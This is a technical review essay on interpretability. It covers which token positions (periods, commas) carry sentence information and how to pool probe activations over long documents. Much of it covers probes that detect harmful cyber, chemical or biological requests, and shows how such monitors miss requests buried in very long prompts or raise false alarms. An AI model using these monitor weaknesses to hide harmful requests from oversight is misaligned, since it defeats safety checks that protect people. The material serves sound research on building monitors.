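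*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models use the information they store at punctuation marks. In one task, a text states whether John and Mark like parties, mentions an invitation to a gala, and ends with "John feels very". The paper measures the difference between the model's scores for "excited" and "nervous".

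One experiment on Pythia-2.8b used activation patching, replacing value vectors with those from a text in which the preferences were reversed. The attention weights were frozen so that the model could not compensate by attending to other tokens. Patching both the phrases about parties and the commas after them reduced the score difference by 75%, compared with 38% for the phrases alone and 37% for the commas alone. The commas therefore mattered about as much as the words that expressed the preference.

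Tigges and colleagues then inserted irrelevant text about hats and walks after sentences that ended in a period, such as "John loves parties." They divided the effect of patching the periods by the effect of patching the phrases.

| Irrelevant tokens inserted | Effect of periods divided by effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

The periods had less than a third of the phrases' effect with no text in between, and slightly more effect than the phrases after 22 tokens. This doesn't show that the model stores more at the periods, because the ratio would also rise if only the phrases' effect shrank. But the relative weight of the two can change a great deal over 22 tokens, so an experiment on isolated sentences could underestimate the importance of periods in longer texts, although these four values come from one model and one task.

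A test on real film reviews gave a smaller effect. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the direction that represents sentiment from every token lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%. Removing it only at commas lowered accuracy to 82%, nearly half as large a drop. Removing the direction from every token also reduced the difference between the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" by 71%, while removing it only at commas reduced that difference by 18%, about a quarter as much. Removing random directions from every token changed both measures by less than 1%.

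Deleting punctuation from the text is a weaker test. When Razzhigaev and colleagues did this, Llama-3-8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9% on exam questions and from 38.8% to 35.9% on questions about long texts. The deletion removes positions where the model could store information, but it also makes the text unusual and sometimes ambiguous, and either effect could explain the drop in accuracy.

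### Why the results differ between models

In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested whether models need the activations at punctuation to answer logic questions, and whether those activations are enough on their own. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small, a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" with "true", "false" or "unknown". In the first test, they set the activations at all periods and question marks to zero, one layer at a time. In the second, they kept only those activations and set all others to zero.

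| Model | Layers where the marks alone are enough | Layers where the model also needs them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7 to 11, the last five | the same five |
| DeepSeek | first and last | first |
| Gemma | 12, 15 and 17 | none |

The GPT-2 result is weaker evidence about sentences than it seems. In each of the last five layers, the question mark was enough by itself, but it is also the final token of the example prompt, where classifiers built on decoders normally produce their answer. If these models do the same, the results for the late layers may show only that the information has already reached that position.

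Periods alone were also enough in layer 7, which is harder to explain. In the example, the periods come before the question, so their activations in a decoder can't contain information about it. Keeping only the periods would leave the model without access to the question. The high accuracy might mean that many answers can be guessed from the facts and rules, or that some prompts have a different order.

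Setting activations to zero also gives the model vectors it never encounters in normal use. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when only the question mark was left intact, but it fell as Chauhan and colleagues restored more of the other tokens while keeping the periods at zero. Restoring information shouldn't make a question harder to answer, so the test must partly measure how the unnatural mixture of vectors disrupts the model.

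A more targeted test supports the idea that periods store facts. Chauhan and colleagues replaced the activation at the first period with the activation at a period in another text, such as the one after "Ben is purple", and asked the model whether Ben was purple. In GPT-2, the replacement influenced the answer most in layer 4. In DeepSeek, the share of answers that followed the other text jumped from about 20% to 60% in layer 4 and then fell back. In both models, replacing the activations at the words of the sentence lost much of its influence by about the same layer, as we would expect if the information had moved to the period. In Gemma, replacing the activation at the period had almost no effect.

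Chauhan and colleagues suggest that Gemma differs because it has a longer context window or because its developers trained it to imitate a larger model. The first explanation doesn't fit their own figures, because DeepSeek depends on periods more than Gemma does even though they list its window as about 16,000 tokens, compared with 8,000 for Gemma and 1,000 for GPT-2. The second may be right, but the models also differ in size, in how they represent token order, and in how they were fine-tuned, which changed all of GPT-2's weights but only small added matrices in the other two.

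Redundancy could explain the disagreement, even if Gemma does store content at periods. A model may keep a sentence's content at the period but still answer from the original words, so that replacing the period changes little. McCoy and colleagues could rebuild sentences from the periods of all seven of their models, including a much larger Gemma. To test for redundancy, one could replace the words and the period separately and then together in the same layer. If replacing both has a much larger effect than the two separate effects combined, the model can probably use either one when the other is replaced.

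### How activations change around a sentence's end

He, Homan and Hinzen (2026), in *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics*, measured how activations change from word to word without decoding any content. They ran Qwen3-4B on complete English stories and averaged the tokens of each word. One measure was the cosine distance between the vectors of neighbouring words. Another was the curvature of the path through these vectors,

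curvature(t) = 1 − cos(hₜ − hₜ₋₁, hₜ₊₁ − hₜ),

where hₜ is the vector for word t. The curvature is low when the step into a word and the step out of it point in similar directions.

The change from word to word peaked at the first word of the new sentence. At the last word of the old sentence, the curvature was lowest and the local intrinsic dimensionality was highest. This dimensionality estimates the number of independent directions in which neighbouring activations vary. Knowing that a word ended a sentence helped predict the curvature and dimensionality, even after He and colleagues accounted for grammatical complexity and how well the word fitted its context. It helped much less in predicting how improbable the word was under the model.

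These measurements show a distinct transition at the end of a sentence, but they don't show whether it happens at the period. He et al. averaged each punctuation mark into the word before it, so their vector for "cold." is the average of the vectors for "cold" and the period. The high dimensionality and low curvature might come from the period, the last word or the averaging itself. Comparing words before periods with words before commas would help, because both vectors would include a punctuation mark.

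Part of the activation at a boundary token probably just marks the boundary. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) examined features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into many components, only a few of which are active at once. In the small model SmolLM2, they found one feature that responds to periods and ellipses at the ends of sentences, and another that responds to a wider range of sentence boundaries. A probe that compares periods with ordinary words could succeed by detecting such features, without using any of the sentence's content.

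### Adding boundaries and training models to find them

If models use boundary tokens as storage, giving them more of these tokens might help. Liu, Li and Xu (2026), in *Think in Sentences*, added a short marker after every sentence in a prompt and its worked examples, so that the model would also write the marker in its answer. Qwen2-7B's accuracy rose from 73.9% to 81.7% on school mathematics problems and from 38.1% to 50.6% on a reading task that requires combining facts from a passage. The much larger DeepSeek-V3 gained 0.3 and 4.0 percentage points on the same tasks.

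Markers at the ends of sentences gave a larger improvement than the same number of markers at random positions. Markers at regular intervals worked best when placed every 32 to 64 tokens, close to the usual sentence length, but still helped less than markers at the ends of sentences. An unusual symbol was more reliable than an extra period or line break, perhaps because periods and line breaks already have other uses in the text.

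These controls show that sentence boundaries are good places for the markers, but they don't explain why. The models attended to the markers more than to ordinary punctuation, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign that the markers organise information. Attention alone can't establish this, since models also attend heavily to the start token while taking almost no information from it. The markers might store content, as filler tokens can, or they might lead the model to write its reasoning in clearer steps. Replacing the activations at the markers with those from another problem would help distinguish these explanations.

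Zhou, Frohmann and colleagues (2026), in *Better Boundary Prediction Does Not Guarantee Better Structural Representation*, removed punctuation and capital letters from about 300,000 financial news articles and trained BERT, GPT-2 and T5 to restore them. This training raised the models' F1 scores on restoration by 10 to 16 points. Zhou and colleagues then fine-tuned the original and retrained models on 17 tasks, such as finding names and judging grammaticality. The retrained models did better in only 9 of the 51 combinations of model and task, and only two of these improvements were statistically significant.

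Many scores fell, but the new training objective may not be the only cause. T5's performance on the tasks also declined overall when Zhou and colleagues trained it on the same articles with ordinary language modelling. The result doesn't establish what larger frozen models represent, because all three models have fewer than a billion parameters and fine-tuning can hide differences in the original activations.

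The two studies are compatible. Liu and colleagues gave models extra positions in the text they were processing. Zhou and colleagues trained models to restore missing punctuation, which a model can do from local clues without storing a sentence's content at its end. A probe's high accuracy at finding sentence boundaries is therefore not evidence that the activations there summarise the sentences.

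### Which positions to include

The positions assigned to a sentence should include its final punctuation. In "The soup was cold. The waiter apologised. Dessert made up for it.", the second sentence should run from position 6 to the period in position 9. For last-token pooling in a decoder, the period is a better default than the last word. With mean pooling, the period contributes only a quarter of this sentence's vector, and less in longer sentences, so an analyst who suspects that it stores a summary should also probe it separately.

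None of these experiments directly compares how much of a sentence can be recovered from its last word and from its period, so it is worth fitting a probe for the property of interest at each position, using the same sentences. If both probes do equally well, cutting the sentence at its last word loses little information about that property. If the probe at the period does better, the analyst should check that its score doesn't come from the type of punctuation, for example by testing only sentences that end in a period.

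Earlier sentences can also affect the result, because the activation at the period in position 9 may still contain information about the complaint in the first sentence. To check, the analyst can train a second probe at position 9 to predict the first sentence's label. If it succeeds, the activation may contain information about both sentences, though the probe could also succeed because the labels of neighbouring sentences are correlated. Running the model on the second sentence alone shows how much of the original probe's accuracy remains without the earlier text.

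The analyst should exclude blank lines from the preceding sentence's set of tokens, because their activations may contain information about the next paragraph. If the tokenizer merges a blank line with the period, the last sentence of a paragraph ends in a different token from the others. Subtracting the average activation for each final token removes part of the resulting difference in activations. The analyst can also report these sentences separately, or use the activation at the last word instead. Replacing paragraph breaks with spaces before running the model would give all the sentences the same ending, but would also change the text the model processes.

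Commas count as boundary tokens too. If the unit is a clause, the comma that closes it is worth testing separately, as a period is, because commas had a large effect in the experiments on sentiment. There is less reason to use the final position in an encoder, because every token can already draw on the whole sentence.

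## One vector or score for a whole document

A label such as "harmful request" or "contains a factual error" can apply to a document of any length. A long document has one label but thousands of activations, which the analyst has to reduce to one vector or one score. Most tokens in a short sentence are at or near the words that matter, but the evidence in a long document may fill only one sentence.

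Some labels, such as genre and topic, avoid this problem because they show in most sentences, so an average over the whole document keeps the signal. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) predicted the genre of a text from its mean activation in Mistral-7B. The best classifiers reached an F1 of 0.98 on machine-written passages in five genres, such as narrative and code, and 0.71 on web texts in eight categories that are harder to tell apart. Both scores were higher than those from a copy of the model with random weights. In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) used learned pooling to predict the topic, theme and style of stories of about 225 words.

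A request for malware in the middle of a large code listing is the opposite case. The document is labeled as containing such a request, but the request's location isn't marked. In machine learning, this is called multiple-instance learning, where labels apply to "bags" of items rather than to individual items.

### How the mean dilutes the evidence

Suppose a linear probe gives every token a score, and the document's score is the average. The document has n tokens, of which k are relevant. Background tokens score μ on average, and relevant ones score μ + Δ. The average is then

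[k(μ + Δ) + (n − k)μ] / n = μ + (k/n)Δ.

Twenty relevant tokens shift the average by 10% of Δ in a text of 200 tokens, but by only about 0.002% of Δ in a text of 900,000 tokens.

A tiny shift would still be detectable if the averages of harmless documents varied even less. If the background scores are independent with standard deviation σ, the average of n of them has a standard deviation of about σ/√n. The shift divided by this noise is

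kΔ / (σ√n).

With Δ = 3σ and 20 relevant tokens, the ratio is 4.2 for 200 tokens but only 0.06 for 900,000. Real documents are even less favourable because they also differ in subject and style, and averaging over more tokens of the same document doesn't remove those differences.

The same formula shows why long texts can help when the evidence is spread out. If a fixed share of the tokens is relevant, k grows with n, so the shift stays the same while the noise shrinks. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) shows this pattern with scores that indicate whether a scientific paper was in a model's training data. The AUROC rose from 0.587 for the first 16 tokens to 0.726 for the first 4,096. The rest of each paper added only 0.003, because most of the remaining variation was between papers. The same statistical argument applies to these scores as to probe scores.

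Learned attention pooling can give the relevant tokens more weight, but its weights still have to sum to 1. If the relevant tokens' attention scores are higher than the background's by a, their share of the weight is

k·exp(a) / (k·exp(a) + n − k).

With k = 20 and a = 5, the 20 tokens get 94% of the weight in a text of 200 tokens and 0.3% in one of 900,000. For them to get 90% in the longer text, a would have to be about 13. Training a probe only on short texts does not require it to learn such a large difference.

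Choosing better fixed weights doesn't solve the problem. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026), a paper on rewarding individual tokens during training, proves this for every weighted sum with non-negative weights. If a single relevant token must always add at least ν times its score, wherever it occurs and however long the text is, then every weight must be at least ν, and the weights for a text of n tokens add up to at least νn. The total contribution of a small constant offset in the background therefore grows without limit as the text gets longer. To avoid this, the analyst needs a rule whose weights depend on the activations, and the simplest is to take the maximum.

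### Why the maximum raises false alarms

The highest token score isn't diluted by the other tokens. But every additional token is another chance for a high score by accident. For n independent background scores with a normal distribution, the highest is roughly

σ√(2 ln n)

above their mean. This gives 3.3σ for 200 tokens and 5.2σ for 900,000. (The formula slightly overstates the typical maximum, but the growth is about right.)

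The increase from 3.3 to 5.2 matters when the threshold was chosen using short texts. Suppose an analyst tests the probe on harmless texts of 200 tokens and sets the threshold at 4σ. About 3 in 100,000 background tokens exceed it, so only 0.6% of these texts cause a false alarm. A harmless text of 900,000 tokens would contain about 28 such tokens, making a false alarm almost certain. Real scores aren't independent or exactly normal. Correlation between neighbouring tokens slows the growth of the maximum, while a few unusual words with extreme scores can make it much larger.

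To take a maximum, the analyst can either score every token and keep the highest score, or take the maximum of each feature across the text and then compute one score. For a linear probe, this order affects the result with a maximum but not with a mean. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (Fujikawa and Sato, 2026) takes the maximum of each feature first to detect false statements in answers. A shared layer turns each activation into a set of learned features, the detector keeps the highest value of each feature, and a linear probe scores the result. The values it keeps can come from different parts of the answer. On long answers from two models, this detector beat probes at fixed positions and a method that scores each token first, and it matched or beat mean pooling.

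Fujikawa and Sato also show that taking the mean weakens the training signal. Suppose each useful feature is active at 5% of the tokens and, among those tokens, the one where the feature is strongest also has the largest activation vector. At the same parameter values, the gradient is at least 20 times as large with max pooling as with the mean. So a probe trained with the mean may learn a rare feature more slowly, as well as dilute it when scoring new texts. This comparison applies to a single moment in training and doesn't guarantee that max pooling produces a better final probe.

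Whichever order the analyst chooses, training should use the same pooling as scoring, just as it should for single sentences.

### Passages of a few hundred tokens

At moderate lengths, the choice of rule usually makes little difference. In Agarwal's benchmark, whose passages mostly have 300 to 500 tokens, most of the 19 pooling rules score within a few hundredths of each other. For most of the 17 concepts, the probes were trained on about 700 positive and 700 negative passages. The table gives the average AUROC for some of the rules.

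| Rule | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Mean of four segment means | 0.780 |
| Mean of all tokens | 0.770 |
| Mean after scaling every activation to length 1 | 0.769 |
| Mean of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs only | 0.768 |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.766 |
| One token chosen at random | 0.765 |
| Last token | 0.764 |
| Maximum in each coordinate | 0.748 |
| Mean of tokens in names | 0.738 |

A single random token did as well as the last one, which suggests that the information is almost everywhere in these passages. Academic tone and bureaucratic style, two of the easiest concepts, are good examples. Differences were larger than average on concepts of medium difficulty, such as toxicity, sentiment and frustration, where the segmented mean beat the last token by 0.042 to 0.113.

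The segmented mean's 0.010 lead in AUROC over the plain mean is hard to believe, because the two rules are nearly identical at this length. In a passage of 301 tokens, for example, the last segment has 73 tokens and the other three have 76 each, so the segmented mean gives tokens in the last segment about 3% more weight than the plain mean does, and the other tokens about 1% less. Keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs changes the average far more, yet it moved the AUROC by only 0.002.

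Shorter passages could explain part of the segmented mean's lead. Toxicity passages can have as few as 15 tokens, and deference passages as few as 8. A 17-token passage is split into segments of 5, 5, 5 and 2 tokens, so the last two tokens receive a quarter of the weight, about twice their share in a plain mean. But these two concepts would each have to gain about 0.08 on average to explain the whole lead. The code may also differ from the published formula, as it seems to for the two first-token rules. The difference between the segmented mean and the plain mean was not significant in Agarwal's ranking test.

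Averaged over all rules and models, the AUROC was only 0.389 for causation, 0.405 for hedging, 0.408 for contrast and 0.412 for legal formality. Guessing on 1,400 passages would normally give a score within about 0.03 of 0.5, so the probes systematically ranked the passages in the wrong order. Agarwal nevertheless describes these scores as near chance and concludes that the models represent the concepts poorly.

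The way Agarwal built the data may explain this. For these concepts, the negative passages are rewritten versions of the positive ones, with words such as "because" or "perhaps" removed or replaced, so each passage has a near twin with the opposite label. The benchmark uses five-fold cross-validation, which trains a probe on four fifths of the passages and tests it on the rest. If it assigned passages to folds at random, the twin of a test passage would be in the training data about 80% of the time. A probe that had partly memorised the twin would then give the test passage the twin's label, which is always wrong. Keeping twins in the same fold would show whether this happened.

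If it did, these concepts also distort the ranking of the rules, because a rule that retains less information about the passage would score closer to 0.5 and appear to do better. The first-token rule's results are consistent with this. It had the lowest overall score, 0.50, yet its average rank (13.00) was slightly better than the last token's (13.12). It would get about that rank by coming first on the five hardest concepts and next to last on the other twelve. The random token may have benefited in the same way.

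McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, found larger differences between rules. They trained probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B to recognise conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. The training examples were synthetic, and the test conversations and documents came from other sources. Learned attention, the mean and an average weighted by the tokens' own scores did best, while the last token was consistently poor. The maximum came close to the best rules only on medical data. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the label usually depends on the whole conversation, but may depend on specific words in the medical data.

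### From short prompts to very long ones

The ranking changed completely when Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested probes on inputs far longer than those used in training. The probes had to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The single-message attacks in the training data had fewer than 10,000 tokens. For the long test prompts, Kramár and colleagues added whole code repositories to short requests, for an average of over 900,000 tokens. They placed the harmful requests before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. They also built long prompts with harmless coding requests to measure false alarms.

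Besides the mean, attention and the maximum, they tested rolling windows, an idea they adapted from McKenzie and colleagues. A window contains the ten most recent tokens. At each position t, the probe computes a weighted average of the scores vⱼ inside the window, with learned attention weights αⱼ:

window(t) = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ, with both sums over j from t − 9 to t.

The document's score is the highest window score. (The actual probe has ten sets of weights and scores, called heads.)

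Windows reduce accidental peaks. With equal weights and independent scores, averaging w tokens divides the noise by √w, so the highest background window in a document is at most about

σ√(2 ln n / w).

For ten tokens per window and 900,000 tokens in total, this is 1.7σ instead of 5.2σ. A harmful request that fills the window keeps its full average score, so it stands out if that average is more than about 1.7σ above the background. If only one token is relevant, averaging divides its score by ten, so it would need to score about 17σ. The window should therefore be about as long as the evidence. The benefit of averaging is smaller when scores are correlated, and neighbouring tokens do tend to have similar scores.

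The table shows how the rules performed. All the probes were trained only on short inputs, except the one marked as trained on long prompts. "Sum of maxima" adds up each head's highest token score.

| Rule | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of token scores | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
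| Maximum of rolling windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Maximum of a running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Sum of maxima | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Sum of maxima, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

On short attacks, every rule missed between 8% and 16%, so a test on short attacks alone would hardly have distinguished the rules. On long attacks, the mean and attention failed, as expected from dilution. Their false alarm rates were low, as they would be for any probe that almost never responds to long prompts. The sums of maxima found nearly every attack but flagged many more harmless prompts, as expected from the growth of the background maximum. These false alarms were far more common with 20 heads, though the number of heads may not be the only reason.

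The running average shows how much window width matters. It gives half the weight to the current token, a quarter to the previous one, and so on, so it smooths over only about three tokens. If scores were independent, its highest background value in a prompt of 900,000 tokens would be about 3.0σ, compared with 1.7σ for a window of ten. It flagged 13.6% of the harmless long prompts, compared with 1.2% for rolling windows. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of width, because the running average also used a simpler linear probe, trained with the mean and scored with a maximum.

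Attention did well after training on long prompts, so the rule itself can work on them. But the activations of such prompts didn't fit into the accelerators' memory, and moving them in and out made training 22 times as expensive. The rolling-window probe came close to the same accuracy without that expense. It loses this advantage when all the documents are about as long as the training texts, and Kramár and colleagues found that attention works very well then.

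An analyst can run a smaller version of this test by taking a short text with clear evidence and adding harmless text until it has 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens. The analyst keeps the threshold fixed and records the misses and false alarms at each length. In a decoder, it also helps to vary where the harmless text goes. Adding it after the evidence leaves the activations at the evidence unchanged, so any loss must come from the pooling. If it comes before the evidence, those activations can change, and a failure may mean that the model represents the evidence differently in a long context.

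### When one window is not enough

A window of ten tokens can still pick up a harmless technical phrase. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studies how to recognise exchanges that seek dangerous chemical or biological information. Legitimate experts use the same terms as people with harmful intentions, so rules that depend on a few high scores tend to flag ordinary scientific discussions.

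Their method first averages the token scores in windows of 16 tokens. It then takes the eight windows with the highest averages and uses the mean of those eight as the document's score:

score = (z₁ + … + z₈) / 8.

During training, the method also adds a penalty for harmless texts in which the window scores vary a lot. Let zₜ be the score of the window that ends at token t, and let pₜ be a weight between 0 and 1 that increases with zₜ. The penalty is the weighted variance

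Σ pₜ(zₜ − m)² / Σ pₜ,

where m is the weighted mean of the window scores. A harmless text with one sharp peak has a high variance, so the probe learns to give such peaks lower scores. The penalty doesn't apply to harmful texts, where the evidence may really occur in separate places.

The table shows an ablation on chemical texts that adds the parts of the method one at a time. Scores are AUROC values in per cent, weighted towards performance at low false-alarm rates.

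| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of attention-weighted windows | 70.1 | 68.0 | 72.4 |
| Windows weighted by their own scores | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Mean of the top eight windows | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Top eight, with penalty on harmless texts | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |
| Top eight, with penalty on all texts | 81.0 | 74.7 | 77.0 |

The full method did best on all three models, but the gains from the second row to the fourth are small. On Llama, the scores for the top eight windows had a standard deviation of 2.8 points, more than the full method's gain over the second row. The gains were larger on biological texts, where the method raised the share of harmful exchanges found by 35.55% relative to strong baselines, at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

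He and colleagues say the improvement comes from requiring several windows to support a decision. The formula doesn't quite require that, because the windows overlap. A window ends at every token, so one isolated token with a very high score appears in 16 consecutive windows and can raise all of the top eight. It adds a sixteenth of its score to the final result, as it would if the rule took only the highest window. Eight neighbouring windows also cover just 23 tokens, about one sentence. The rule does help against accidental peaks narrower than this, but much of its effect may come from how the probe trains. To require evidence from separate parts of a text, the analyst could choose windows that don't overlap.

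The method in the first row of the table, which Kramár and colleagues selected for very long prompts, did worst here. This is consistent with their choice because the chemical and biological exchanges averaged only about 3,000 tokens, so the background text had far fewer chances to produce a high-scoring window, and the harmless texts were much closer to the harmful ones in vocabulary. On general high-stakes texts of about 300 tokens, the top-eight method trailed the best alternative by up to 1.4 points. It also did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms. The mean of the top eight windows grows with length, though more slowly than a maximum does, so its threshold also needs checking at every length.

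If the label depends on complete statements, the analyst can split the document into sentences instead of fixed windows. The analyst still has to choose between averaging the sentence scores and taking the highest, whether the sentences are encoded alone or in context. For the review "The soup was cold. The waiter apologised. Dessert made up for it.", averaging the three sentence vectors gives the apology a third of the weight, while averaging all fifteen tokens (words and full stops) gives it 4/15, or 27%. The difference grows when a document mixes very short and very long sentences.

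### Pooling over text that the model writes

All these rules use activations from the document itself. The analyst can also pool activations from the model's response to the document. If every response has 128 tokens, the number of pooled positions does not depend on the document's length.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, tested this with 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia. They asked Qwen3-14B, which never saw the images, to imagine the scene in each caption and let it write 128 tokens. They then compared the similarities between the captions' vectors with the similarities between vectors that an image model computed from the pictures. The alignment score is high if captions of similar pictures also have similar vectors.

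The mean activation over the generated tokens had an alignment of 0.410, compared with 0.184 for the mean over the prompt. It also aligned better than the activation at any single generated token, whereas averaging over the prompt was no better than using one of the tokens near its end. The generated tokens seem to contain different parts of the relevant information, so combining them helps. Mixing the vectors from three separate responses to the same caption improved the alignment further.

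Averaging also reduces noise, which could raise the score without adding any information about the scene. Wang and colleagues checked this by adding random noise to the averaged vectors. The original averages aligned better than the noisy versions when captions were paired with the correct images, but this advantage disappeared when the pairs were shuffled, so the improvement depends on information about the right image. The gap between 0.410 and 0.184 may still be partly due to the choice of layer, because the main comparisons use the last layer, whereas the prompt's activations aligned best in the middle layers.

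The activations of a response also differ from those of the document because they depend on the instruction, on what the model already knows about the subject, and on any mistakes it makes while writing. In one example, a weaker model placed a Dublin power station in Canada. When Qwen3 processed text by that model, alignment improved at first but fell as more tokens entered the average. Pooling over a response can therefore show how the model interprets a document, but not which sentence of the document contains the evidence. Wang and colleagues used short captions, so it is unclear whether a response would reflect one harmful sentence in a text of 900,000 tokens.

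Generated text doesn't always add information that a probe can use. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's forecast of a real event would be correct. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, the probes reached an AUROC of about 0.76. Their final probe, which reads the activations late in the response, also reached 0.76.

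The pooling rule affected how well the probe's output worked as a probability. Attention probes separated correct from incorrect forecasts well but were overconfident. Covariance pooling separated them about as well and was much better calibrated. It averages the products of pairs of learned features, rather than the activations themselves. Suppose two features are both 1 at the first token of a text and both 0 at the second. In another text, only the first feature is 1 at the first token, and only the second feature is 1 at the second. Each feature's mean is 0.5 in both texts, but the average product is 0.5 in the first text and 0 in the second. Covariance pooling can therefore detect that two features occur at the same token, which the means don't show.

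The chosen covariance probe's predicted probabilities differed from actual frequencies by 0.044 on average, compared with 0.093 for the confidence the model stated in words. On another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the plain mean had a gap of 0.054, so a more complex rule isn't always necessary. AUROC doesn't measure these gaps, because it depends only on the order of the scores. An analyst who wants to use a document's score as a probability has to check it against actual frequencies on documents of the same kind and length.
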